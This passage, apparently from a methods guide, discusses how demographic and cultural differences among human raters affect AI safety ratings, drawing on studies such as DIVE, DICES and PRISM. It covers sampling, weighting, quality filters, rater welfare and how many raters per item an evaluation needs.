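| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
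| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

If we draw one score from a woman and one from a man, matched for age, ethnicity and the topic of the image, the woman's score for harm to herself is higher with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Tests of this kind normally count a tie as half. A Black rater's score exceeds a White rater's with probability 0.57, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups. For the youngest raters against the oldest, the probability is 0.503. This difference is far too small to matter, though it is statistically significant because there are almost 32,000 ratings.

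When raters guessed how others would react, the gaps shrank to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 between Black and White raters. People seem to differ more in their own reactions than in their idea of what might upset somebody. A developer who wants to find differences between groups should ask raters about their own reactions, because asking only about "people in general" would hide part of the gap.

Small gaps in scores can still change whether an image is judged unsafe. To find out how often, Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that developers typically use. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and counted the image as unsafe for that set if the average exceeded a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that were unsafe for the group but not for the others in at least half of the draws.

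Of the 450 "bias" images, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the remaining raters passed. White raters passed 17 bias images that the others flagged, a weaker trend in the other direction. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

These counts probably include some noise. Each image received about 32 ratings across five ethnic groups, so each group supplied only about six. Drawing five of those six ratings 100 times mostly resamples the same people, so it doesn't show how another six South Asian raters would have judged the image. Running the same simulation on randomly assembled groups would show how many images a group uniquely flags by chance.

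### The gap with policy raters and classifiers

Five policy raters had already judged every image, and Rastogi and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. By majority vote, the policy raters judged 24% of the images unsafe, while ShieldGemma flagged 25% and LlavaGuard 34%. The majority vote and both classifiers all rated 307 of the 450 bias images (68%) safe, but only 38% of the explicit images and 35% of the violent ones.

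Judged against the diverse raters' most common score, the policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all missed a large share of the harmful images in the bias category. The policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones. This is probably because recognising a stereotype takes more cultural knowledge than recognising nudity or blood.

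This doesn't prove that trained raters miss bias. Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each person's two scores, so someone who found an image harmless but thought others might object counted as finding harm. The policy raters' backgrounds are also unknown, so we can't tell from the data whether they passed the images because of their training or because of who they were.

The DICES experts were usually stricter than the raters, but DIVE's policy raters were often more lenient. Trained judges therefore aren't consistently stricter or more lenient than other raters, so a developer can't correct for the gap just by raising or lowering the pass mark.

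### Images chosen because people disagreed

The DIVE images came from a public challenge in which people tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. Each image had six votes, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters. Rastogi and colleagues prioritized images with the most evenly split votes and, among those, favored images where most policy raters disagreed with the submitter.

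Images with two, three or four "unsafe" votes made up 17% of the original collection of about 5,200 images and 53% of DIVE. Images that all six raters had called unsafe made up 44% of the original collection but under 6% of DIVE. DIVE also includes a further 366 images that all five policy raters had passed, which helps to explain why the policy raters look so lenient.

This was a reasonable way to study disagreement cheaply, but the gaps may not hold for ordinary items. Suppose our imaginary company tests 12,000 replies and 5% of them, or 600, are as contested as DIVE's bias images. If a group reverses the verdict on 6% of those and none of the rest, it changes 36 verdicts. Applying the 6% to all 12,000 replies would predict 720. DICES has a similar limitation, because people wrote its conversations to provoke the chatbot.

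### The group association index

Comparing average scores doesn't reveal whether a group has a shared view of its own. Two groups could have the same average while one has a consistent view and the other is a collection of people with nothing in common. Rastogi and colleagues measure this with the group association index:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

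An index of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. A higher value suggests a distinct shared perspective. For Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreement was 0.326 within the group and 0.235 with others, so the index was about 1.38, the highest in the study. Black raters aged 28 to 43 had an index of 1.29, and older Black raters had one of 1.06.

Combining attributes revealed differences that barely showed up by age alone, where the youngest group had an index of only 1.04. Combining age and gender added little, however. After a correction for testing many groups at once, only Black raters as a whole and the two younger groups of Black raters clearly stood out.

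Young Black raters had the highest index, meaning they disagreed less with one another than with other people, but their agreement of 0.326 was still far below the usual minimum of 0.667. The index also doesn't measure whether a group's harm scores are high or low. Young White raters had an index of 1.19, for example, although White raters gave the lowest harm scores on average.

An index below 1 can indicate a problem with the category itself. East Asian raters aged 44 or over had an index of 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. To fill this group, Rastogi and colleagues combined people the recruitment site listed as "East Asian" with people it listed as "Middle Eastern". There is no obvious reason to expect these two populations to share a view of a stereotype.

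### Separating people, items and groups

Raw averages can mislead when people rate different items. If group C's raters happen to receive the nastiest replies, they will look strict even if they are no stricter than anyone else. A multilevel model addresses this by estimating several sources of variation together:

rating = overall average + rater effect + item effect + remainder

The rater effect is how much stricter or more lenient a person is than average, and the item effect is how harmful an item seems compared with the others. The researcher then adds terms for age, gender and ethnicity and checks how much the unexplained variance between raters falls. If it falls from 0.40 to 0.38, these three traits account for 5% of the stable differences in strictness between people.

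In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) applied this model to eight datasets. They examined 1,062 candidate records to find these eight, because hardly any researchers report both their raters' demographics and where the raters come from. To measure culture, they grouped countries into zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and other values.

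| Dataset | What people rated | Fall in rater variance from demographics | Fall in rater variance from culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Harm in AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| PRISM | The rater's own chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |
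| D3 | Offensive comments | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxic comments | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Severity | How serious various harmful topics are | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Average | | 5.25% | 5.08% |

Demographics and culture look about equally important on average, but the average for culture falls to about 3.2% without the CulturalFrames dataset. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so it is hard to tell whether differences in ratings come from stricter raters or worse images. D3 didn't record ethnicity, which may be why demographics explain so little there.

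In PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, each person held their own conversations with chatbots and then rated them. The data that Saakyan and colleagues used cover about 1,300 people from more than ten countries, who rated about 7,500 conversations. These conversations are more realistic than a list of prepared prompts, and people can raise subjects that a benchmark's writers would never think of. But nobody else rates the same conversation, so if raters in one country give lower scores, they may be stricter, or they may have asked about more difficult subjects.

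Adding culture to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions of ratings in six of the eight datasets. DIVE was one of the two exceptions, perhaps because all its raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Across all eight datasets, adding culture reduced rater variance by a further 4.6% on average.

### Items that only one culture finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items on which cultures reach opposite verdicts. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether people's values are more traditional or secular, and whether people prioritize economic and physical security or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if the majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe.

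About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets. For example, one comment in D3 expresses disgust at the Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did, so a panel without the first five would have unanimously rated it inoffensive.

In DICES-990, 130 of the 990 conversations (13%) were culturally sensitive. Only raters in the traditional, security-minded quadrant objected to 107 of them, and only raters in the secular, self-expressive quadrant objected to the other 23. All the raters lived in India or the United States, so Indian raters presumably objected to 107 conversations that American raters would have accepted. However, Aroyo and colleagues say the dataset compares recruitment platforms as well as countries, so part of the gap may come from how they recruited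 the raters.

The 10% figure probably overestimates real cultural disagreement. A quadrant needed only three ratings of an item to count. Suppose two quadrants have three raters each, and every rater is equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe". About 22% of such items would qualify as culturally sensitive by chance alone. The problem is usually smaller, because most of the datasets have many more ratings per item and few items are so evenly split. But when Saakyan and colleagues required a probability above 0.7 instead of 0.5, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3%. They call their results a rough estimate.

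### Why group labels predict individuals poorly

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes the people in it. Women in DIVE gave higher harm scores than men on average, but a guess that a particular woman gave a higher score than a particular man would be right only 55% of the time.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much knowing people's demographic groups helps to predict their individual ratings. It used 111,780 ratings of whether online comments were toxic, from 5,002 people in the United States. One model learned how each person tended to rate from their earlier ratings. A second model also learned what people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation had in common. For a third, the researchers shuffled the group labels, so that a man might be labelled a woman.

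Using the real groups did not improve accuracy over using the shuffled ones. For women, the three models scored 62.23, 62.25 and 62.41 on an accuracy measure where 100 is perfect. The differences between the models were not statistically significant for any group.

This is good evidence that once we know how someone rates, their demographics add very little. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, because a company hiring new raters doesn't yet know how they rate. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes can still be a useful starting guess. They also used a broad idea of toxicity, and expect groups to matter more when the content is about the groups themselves.

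Another study, which was not about safety, found similar answers across most groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Women chose the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. The figure was 42% in both England and the United States. Answers differed most clearly by age, with people under 35 choosing the more empathetic action 47% of the time and older groups 41% or 42%.

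Taubenfeld and colleagues compare averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences could cancel out. If women were more empathetic than men about friends and less so about colleagues, the averages could still match. The raters were also mostly American or British, and the comparison doesn't include ethnicity, which made the most difference in DIVE.

A broader study, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), analysed four datasets of offensive, toxic and hateful comments with a multilevel model that also included features of the text, such as the number of slurs. In a large set of toxicity ratings, the source of Orlikowski's data, the only rater characteristics that mattered in all three samples tested were two attitudes: whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular comment, and whether the rater thought the site should remove it. Age and gender didn't have a consistent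 effect of their own.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, because wanting a comment removed may be almost the same thing as rating it toxic. It also comes from only one of the four datasets, since the others didn't ask these questions about each comment in the same way.

Maurer's other results are more useful for choosing raters because they link types of people to types of text. Older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. There were also signs that women rated comments containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men did. Both patterns could disappear in an overall average if most comments contain no such words.

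### How a small average gap reverses a verdict

We can reconcile these findings with an example. Suppose group C and everyone else rate 1,000 of the assistant's replies. For 960 of them, 10% of each group calls the reply unsafe. The other 40 are jokes about group C's religion, and 80% of group C calls them unsafe, compared with 30% of everyone else.

A majority of group C rates each of the 40 jokes unsafe, while a majority of everyone else accepts each one. A person's group doesn't predict their ratings of the other 960 replies, so over all 1,000 replies group C says "unsafe" only slightly more often than everyone else (12.8% of the time, compared with 10.8%). A company that looked only at these averages could conclude that it didn't need group C on its panel, and then release an assistant that tells the jokes.

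The multilevel model used on the eight datasets would also understate this kind of difference, because its demographic terms measure whether a group is stricter overall, and group C is hardly stricter. To find the 40 jokes, a researcher has to let the group effect vary with the subject of the item or compare the verdicts on each item directly. The 5% average shows that groups differ little in general strictness, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree about specific content.

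Developers should report the size of the gap between groups on each reversed item as well as the number of reversals, because some reversals deserve more attention than others. If 80% of one group and 30% of another call a reply unsafe, the reversal shows a large disagreement. If the figures are 51% and 49%, the majority verdicts still differ, but the groups' ratings are almost the same, and a second panel might well reverse the verdicts again.

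### What raters' explanations add

Demographic categories also don't show why people give a rating. DIVE's raters left 5,372 written comments and could choose "unsure" if they couldn't make sense of an image or lacked the cultural background to judge it.

Two raters from the same demographic group can give an image the same score even when only one of them understands it. Suppose both score it 0, but one explains, "Just a strange pic," while the other writes that it accurately shows a religious ceremony. If the image contains a coded insult, the first rater has probably missed it, so that rater's score shouldn't count as evidence that the group doesn't mind the insult.

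Comments can also reveal that people gave the same score for different reasons. Two people might give an image a high harm score, one because it demeans an ethnic group and the other because a badly drawn hand disturbs her. From the scores alone, both would appear to have noticed the demeaning content.

Written reasons take time to read and are easy to fake, so requiring them for every item would be wasteful. Asking for one sentence whenever a rater chooses "unsure" or disagrees with most of the panel would catch many of these cases. It may also help distinguish careless raters from sincere ones with unusual views, which the speed checks in DICES couldn't do reliably.

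### Choosing which differences to sample for

Sampling for every difference isn't feasible. DIVE's two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups already make 30 combinations, with about 21 raters in each. Splitting each combination into four cultural quadrants would make 120, and keeping the same number of raters in each would require more than 2,500 people. Including religion, disability or income would require even more.

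A developer choosing raters should start with the type of harm. In DIVE, ratings differed most between ethnic groups for bias, so a developer with a limited budget should spend most of it on ethnically and culturally varied raters for stereotypes and hate speech. For explicit or violent images, a mixed panel with fewer quotas may be enough, although South Asian raters flagged several that others passed. The raters should always include people whom the content targets. For instance, Maurer and colleagues recommend that many women of different backgrounds rate comments containing slurs against women.

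The choice of raters also depends on where people will use the system. Saakyan and colleagues recommend sampling by cultural quadrant as well as age, gender and ethnicity. If raters haven't described their own culture or values, they would use the country where a rater was born or has lived longest, because a recent immigrant's current address is a poor guide to how they grew up. Quadrants are very coarse, however. For a release in a single country, differences between regions, religions or castes are more likely to matter, and someone who knows the country should choose which ones to use.

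Attitudes are harder to sample for, because a company can't know what raters think of a reply until they have seen it. But it can ask them beforehand about experiences and values that might affect their ratings, such as whether they have been targets of online abuse. In D3, people who cared strongly about protecting the vulnerable rated comments differently from others. Maurer and colleagues split the raters in two and found this difference in both halves.

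A pilot can then show which of these differences matter for the system in question. The company could ask a broad pool of people to rate a few hundred items, including ordinary ones, record more about the raters than it plans to sample for, and look for groups that reach opposite verdicts on particular subjects. It should check any difference on new raters before paying for a quota. When Maurer and colleagues split D3's raters in two, only about half of the effects appeared in both groups, even though the comments and instructions were the same.

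A pilot gives stronger evidence for adding a group to the panel than for leaving one out. A pilot with 10 members of group C and 90 other people would usually be too small to confirm even a 20-point gap between them on any one joke. The company should therefore keep members of group C on the panel for jokes about their religion even if the pilot finds no difference.

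## Recruiting the raters and deciding how many are needed

Before recruiting raters, the company should write down which population it wants the panel to represent. This may be current users for one safety question and all adults in the country for another. If group C makes up 10% of adults but only 4% of users, choosing users instead of all adults cuts the group's share of the panel by more than half.

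The company then needs a list of people to recruit from, which survey researchers call a sampling frame. Every list leaves somebody out. A list of postal addresses omits people without a home, and an electoral roll omits residents who can't vote. A recruitment platform's list contains only people who have signed up.

Rastogi and colleagues recruited the raters for DIVE, their study of AI-generated images, through Prolific, a platform where people sign up for paid research. They accepted only people in the United States or the United Kingdom who were fluent in English and had at least a technical or community college education. Raters also needed an approval rate of at least 95, roughly the percentage of their past work that researchers had accepted, and had to have agreed in advance to see harmful content.

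Each filter has a sensible purpose, but together they select a much narrower population than "adults in two countries". The last one is a particular problem for a study of harm, because people who find violent or sexual images most upsetting are probably the least likely to volunteer. DIVE's harm scores may therefore be lower than the general public's would be. Rastogi's team could hardly have shown the images to people who hadn't agreed to see them. They could only report the filter, which they did, so readers can allow for it.

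### Random samples and quotas

Once the company has a list, it can choose people at random or fill quotas. In a random sample, everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so the company can calculate how far its results are likely to differ from those it would get if everyone on the list took part. The calculation assumes that the people selected agree to participate. If 2,000 people receive an invitation and 200 accept, those 200 are not a random sample of the list, because they chose to take part.

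With quotas, the company decides how many people it wants from each group and recruits until each quota is full. DIVE used this method, which is quick and guarantees the number of raters from each group. But if the quota for group C is ten, the first ten members to respond will fill it, and they may be heavy users of the platform and unlike most of the group. Where the list allows it, it is better to invite people at random within each group and to draw replacements at random too.

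The company also has to decide whether to set quotas for combinations of categories. Suppose it wants 100 raters, including 50 women and 10 members of group C. It could meet both quotas with ten women from group C and no men from it. It could not then tell whether they objected to a joke because they were women or because they belonged to group C. Separate quotas for the men and women of group C prevent this.

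The number of quotas grows quickly when they are crossed. DIVE had 30, and Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each. They split the 1,000 images among the members of each quota, so that each group rated 936 images on average. This gave very even coverage, but usually only one or two people from any crossed group rated a given image. We can learn very little from a single older Latino man's rating about what older Latino men think of that image, although we can learn more from all their ratings together.

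Recruiters are also limited to the categories a platform offers. DIVE, for example, filled its "South Asian" quota with people whom Prolific listed as either South Asian or Southeast Asian. The study had only two gender groups because its organisers thought they couldn't recruit enough people of other genders for every combination. If the platform doesn't record religion, the company will have to ask about it in a short screening survey and should let people decline to answer.

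### What weighting can repair

A panel rarely ends up with exactly the right mix of people. Analysts correct for this by giving more weight to people from groups that are too small on the panel:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the panel

Suppose an online panel of 1,000 people contains 780 from group A, 180 from group B and 40 from group C. Group C makes up 10% of the population but only 4% of the panel, so each of its members gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5. Each member of group A gets a weight of about 0.9. If 80% of group C and 30% of everyone else object to a joke, the raw panel figure is 32% and the weighted figure is 35%, which matches the population.

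Weighting works only if the 40 members of group C resemble the rest of the group, because it counts their answers more heavily but can't add the opinions of people who never joined. The 40 may be younger and less devout than most of the group, because they joined through an English-language website. If only half of them object, the weighted figure falls to 32%, even though the weighted panel has exactly the right proportion of each group.

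If nobody from group C is on the panel, the weight is 0.10 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The company knows that 30% of the other 90% object to the joke, which is 27% of the population. The total share that objects could be anywhere from 27%, if nobody in group C objects, to 37%, if everyone in it does. An analyst could narrow the range by assuming that members of group C think like other people of the same age and gender, but the company wanted group C on the panel to test that assumption.

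Online panels exclude people without internet access, and English-only panels exclude people who don't read English well enough. These people can still be harmed, for example when an official uses an assistant to help decide on an application from someone who has never been online. To reach them, the company could telephone, send interviewers, lend people a device, or work with local organisations. Each method costs more and may change the answers, since some people will be less frank with an interviewer than with a screen. If the company can't afford any of them, it should state that its results don't cover these people.

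Weights also have a price when the company has made its panel uneven on purpose. Suppose it wants an overall average from the earlier panel of 40, 30 and 30 people. A common approximation is:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Here the weights are 1.75, 0.67 and 0.33, and the effective size is about 72. So for the overall average, the 100 people are about as informative as 72 people in the right proportions. In return, the company hears from 30 members of group C instead of 10, which seems worthwhile if the test includes jokes about group C's religion.

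The company should record the whole process, including how many people from each group it invited and how many agreed, finished and passed the quality checks. It should also list the groups its method couldn't reach. A reader who sees only the final 70/20/10 split can't tell whether the members of group C were easy to find or the only ten on the platform.

### Checking effort without removing dissent

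Some raters click through without reading, so a company has good reason to look for them. DIVE checked for them fairly carefully. Each rater was supposed to see 50 images plus five harmless ones, such as a photo of an Irish dog, and to mark those five "not at all harmful". Rastogi and colleagues first marked 20 people as low quality because they had rated fewer than 45 images or answered fewer than four of the five checks.

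Software then flagged other raters for doing badly on the harmless images, finishing in under 20 minutes, writing fewer than two comments, giving inconsistent answers or choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times. Before deciding whether to remove a flagged rater, somebody read the person's answers, looked at the time spent on each image and considered whether a mistake was reasonable. A rater who had left substantial comments could be kept. The team ended up with 637 raters from the 690 to 750 it had set out to recruit, a loss of between 8% and 15%.

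Most of these checks measure effort, but the limit on "not harmful" answers could also catch sincerely tolerant raters, the same risk as in DICES, the chatbot study described earlier. No matching limit applied to raters who found nearly everything harmful, although the harmless images would have caught some of them. The reviewers also treated identical scores for "harm to self" and "harm to others" as a possible sign of low effort, but someone who believes other people react much as they do would honestly give identical scores.

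An effort check compares a rater's answer with a plain fact or the rater's own earlier answers. An agreement check, which compares it with other people's opinions, is much riskier on a panel whose members were recruited because they differ.

| Check | Whom it should catch | Whom it may remove by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each item | People who don't read | Fast readers |
| A question with a factual answer, such as which animal is in the picture | People who don't look | People with poor eyesight or weak English |
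| The same item shown twice | People who answer at random | People who change their minds |
| Share of "safe" answers | People who always press the same button | Sincerely tolerant raters |
| Agreement with the majority | Careless raters | Anyone with a minority view |

Suppose the company has a panel of 1,000 people, 100 of them from group C, and removes anyone who disagrees with the majority on more than half of ten jokes about group C's religion. Each member of group C has an 80% chance of calling any one joke unsafe, and everyone else has a 30% chance. Overall, about 35% of ratings are "unsafe", so the majority verdict is normally "safe". If ratings are otherwise independent, the rule removes about 5% of everyone else and 97% of group C, leaving about three of its members.

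The remaining ratings would agree more closely, so inter-rater reliability would probably rise, and the company might take this as proof that the filter had worked.

Requiring a minimum approval rate can have a similar effect over time. If other researchers on a platform reject work because it differs from the majority, the approval rates of people with unusual views will fall, and they will eventually stop receiving invitations. A company that requires a rate of 95% then excludes these people because of rejections it never saw.

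It is safer to remove raters only on evidence that they made little effort, and to treat disagreement as a reason to check for that evidence. The company should write its removal rules before it sees the ratings, publish how many people it removed from each group, and calculate its results with and without those people. If the safety score changes noticeably when they are included, the score depends partly on the choice of filter.

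### Pay, consent and disturbing material

Rating unsafe content can be unpleasant. DIVE's raters first read the instructions and saw examples of the kinds of explicit and violent images in the study, which helped them decide whether to continue. Each prompt then appeared with its image hidden, and raters could reveal the image or skip it. They could also leave the study at any time. Rastogi and colleagues encouraged breaks and pointed raters to resources on psychological wellbeing. An internal review board approved the study, and participants consented to the use of their data for research.

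These protections can conflict with the quality checks. If skipped images don't count as ratings, anyone who skipped more than about ten of the 55 would fall below DIVE's minimum of 45 and be excluded from the main results. The skipped images may be among the most harmful in the set, so a company should count skips separately and report them for each item and group. It should also pay people who stop early for at least the time they have spent, because people are less free to leave if they would lose the whole fee.

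DIVE paid $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. The standard deviation was 21 minutes, and someone slower than average by that much, at 58 minutes, earned about $23 an hour. A flat fee pays slow readers less per hour, including many people working in a second language, and they may be the raters the company found hardest to recruit. Paying by the hour up to a generous limit would be fairer.

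Much less is public about people who do this work as a job. A DIVE rater saw 50 images, while a contractor's employee may see such material every day, often under targets for speed. AILuminate's documentation omits its raters' pay. A company that buys ratings from a contractor should ask what workers earn per hour, counting unpaid waiting time. It should also ask how long they look at disturbing material each day, whether counselling is available, and whether they can refuse a task without penalty.

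### What a panel costs

DIVE's quotas required 690 to 750 raters. Paying each rater $22.50 would cost about $15,500 to $16,900 before the platform's fees, or roughly $20,200 to $21,900 if those fees added 30%. The researchers' time, including the manual review of flagged raters, would cost extra.

Each person rated about 50 images, so one rating cost about 45 cents. At that rate, the 36,000 ratings in the company's original plan would cost $16,200, and a smaller study of 6,000 ratings would cost $2,700. Companies that spend millions of dollars training a model can easily afford this, so cost is a weak reason to limit a panel of ordinary raters to five. Experts and people who can't be recruited online cost far more.

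### More items or more raters

Suppose the company has settled on 6,000 ratings. It can spread them thinly over many replies or concentrate them on a few. The standard error of a share measures how much the share would typically vary if the company repeated the exercise with different raters:

standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of raters)

The standard error is largest when the share is one half. With five raters, it is then √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 5), or about 0.22, so a reply that half the population would call unsafe could easily look like one that 30% or 70% would call unsafe. The figures for group C extend the earlier calculation for three raters to larger panels.

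| Split of 6,000 ratings | Standard error for one reply | Replies that nobody from group C rates | Standard error of the average over all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 replies × 5 raters | 22 points | 59% | 1.6 points |
| 300 replies × 20 raters | 11 points | 12% | 2.2 points |
| 60 replies × 100 raters | 5 points | Almost none | 4.1 points |

The values in the last column change in the opposite direction from those in the others. If the company wants only the average share of raters who call a reply unsafe, it does best with many replies and few raters for each. It needs many raters for a particular reply to learn what people in general, or group C, think of it.

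We can see why from the sources of error in the average:

variance of the average ≈ (variance between items ÷ items) + (variance between raters ÷ people) + (remaining variance ÷ ratings)

The figures in the table assume standard deviations of 30 points between items, 15 points between raters in strictness, and 22 points for everything else. They also assume 120 raters who give 50 ratings each. Adding items reduces the error from the choice of items, but not the error from differences in raters' strictness if the same people do all the rating. If only five people rated all 1,200 replies, the standard error would rise from 1.6 to 6.8 points, even though the company would still have 6,000 ratings and five per reply. A benchmark's documentation should therefore give the total number of raters as well as the number of ratings per item.

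Using few raters also makes verdicts hard to reproduce. If five people drawn at random rate one of the jokes that 35% of the population would call unsafe, a majority of them will still call it unsafe about 24% of the time. Two separate panels of five would reach opposite verdicts on it 36% of the time, and two panels of 20 about 10% of the time.

### The simulation studies

Hiring thousands of panels to see which split works best would be too expensive, so researchers simulate them. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes one such study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The peer-reviewed paper is *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026).

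The team fitted a simulator to existing human ratings, including DICES and a collection of 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity. The simulator generates ratings from a large pool of people and from two models. Model A's ratings follow the same pattern as the people's, while model B's contain added errors, so the researchers know that A is better. They then checked whether a statistical test detects this at the usual standard, where a gap as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. They tried from one to 500 raters per item.

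Korn and Welty conclude that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. They found that the best way to split a budget between items and raters depends on the metric. Accuracy, which measures how often a model matches the majority verdict, generally improved more with extra items, while metrics that compare the whole spread of opinion improved more with extra raters. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that one of the metrics sensitive to that spread also needed the smallest total budget.

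About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough, depending on the metric. For every dataset, at least one metric reached significance with 1,000 ratings or fewer, but a company that has already chosen a different metric may need many more.

An earlier simulation by the same group found that more ratings were needed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even with 1,000 items, a comparison needed at least 25 raters per item on one common metric, or 25,000 ratings. It used ratings on a numerical scale, whereas the later study used categories. The number of ratings needed also depends heavily on the gap between the models, because two nearly equal models are much harder to tell apart.

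Homan and colleagues explain why the best split between items and raters per item depends on the metric. Suppose model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12, and the metric counts how many items each model wins. If a new set of raters changes A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so steadier ratings of that item add little and another item would help more. If the metric instead averages the errors, every such change affects the result, and having more raters per item makes these changes smaller.

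### Keeping track of who gave each rating

These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but a strict rater is strict on all 50 of her items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by resampling real raters along with all their ratings. DICES suited the method because every rater had judged every conversation.

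One of their metrics was mean absolute error. If 35% of people call a reply unsafe and a model's ratings imply 20%, the error for that reply is 15 points, and the metric averages these errors over all replies. With 1,000 ratings in total and 30% of the worse model's ratings altered at random, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 when the researchers ignored who gave each rating and 100 when they kept track of it.

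I wouldn't treat 100 as a precise target. Above ten raters, Pandita and colleagues tested only multiples of 20 up to 100, so the true optimum could be higher. When they altered 20% of the ratings instead of 30%, the best number of raters rose only from 80 to 100, but the number of ratings needed rose from 1,000 to 2,500. When they measured accuracy at the 20% level, no number of ratings up to 50,000 was enough once they tracked the raters. I'm more confident in the broader lesson that failing to account for repeated raters makes a study look more reliable than it is.

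The results for the toxicity dataset were quite different. For accuracy, one rating per comment was best, whether or not the simulation kept each batch of comments with its own raters. Keeping batches with their raters raised the total number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500. For mean absolute error, doing so raised the best number of raters from nine to 20.

Part of the difference may come from the data. Only about five people had rated each toxic comment, so a simulated panel of 20 counted the same five people several times. When the team cut DICES down to five raters, its results looked more like the toxicity results. Most datasets have similarly few raters per item, so they can't show much about the value of adding another 95.

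Small budgets also limit how many conversations can be rated: a thousand ratings with 100 raters per item covers only ten. That may be enough to detect errors that a simulator has scattered at random over every item, but a real assistant fails on particular subjects, and ten conversations are too few to cover each of AILuminate's 12 hazards once. Homan and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of test estimates only sampling error. It doesn't detect whether the sample of people or prompts was unrepresentative from the start.

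### Why translators point the other way

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a study of machine translation, recommends nearly the opposite. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 English documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. Three translators rated each document's translations. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and measured how often a repeat study would confirm every significant difference in the first study's ranking.

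Riley and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, results were consistently more stable when each document went to one translator than when half as many documents each went to two. They therefore recommend collecting one rating per item and rating as many items as possible.

The disagreement with the Google simulations is smaller than it looks. The translation researchers wanted an average score to rank systems, and the formula above already favours more items for an average. Google's team also found that extra items usually helped more when the goal was to match the majority. The translators were experienced professionals following a detailed error scheme. Some were harsher than others, but all looked for the same kinds of mistake. Members of the public who rate a religious joke may not share a standard, and the company may want to measure their differences rather than average them away.

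The researchers also tested different ranges of ratings per item. Riley and colleagues compared one rating per item with two, so their results don't show whether 20 would be useful. They caution that their advice may not apply to non-expert raters, and that they studied rankings rather than the quality of a single system. A safety test usually has to establish whether one assistant is good enough, as well as whether it beats another.

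Their other advice applies better here. The German rankings were roughly twice as stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when translations were assigned freely. A company comparing two versions of its assistant should show both versions' replies to the same raters, so that a lenient rater helps both equally.

Riley and colleagues also weakly recommend adjusting each rater's scores so that everyone has the same average and spread. This could seriously distort safety ratings. If members of group C give higher harm scores because the replies harm them more, the adjustment would remove most of the evidence of that difference.

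### Matching the number to the decision

A small panel of raters may be enough for a pass-or-fail decision, unless the result is close. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for checking whether an LLM judge can stand in for human raters, gave the same result with three raters per item as with ten in 49 of 55 cases. The cases came from six datasets on which people often disagree, including DICES-350. In the other six cases, the judge failed with three raters and passed with ten, and all six were close to the pass-fail boundary. The same tests suggest using at least 100 items.

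Other uses need more raters. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) took sentence pairs with labels from 100 people each and trained models on varying numbers of those labels. About ten labels per item gave most of the possible improvement in predicting how people's answers would split. Learning which items people would disagree about took roughly 20 to 50. Kohli expects the exact numbers to change with the task, and the main experiment wasn't about safety. But a company that wants to find the replies people disagree about should probably budget for more raters than one that wants to estimate the typical answer.

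To study one group, the company should recruit from that group directly. To estimate the share of group C that objects to a joke, within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the company needs about 96 raters from the group. If it drew raters at random from the whole population, it would need about 960 people per joke to include that many. An estimate within 20 points takes about 24 members of the group, or about 240 people drawn at random.

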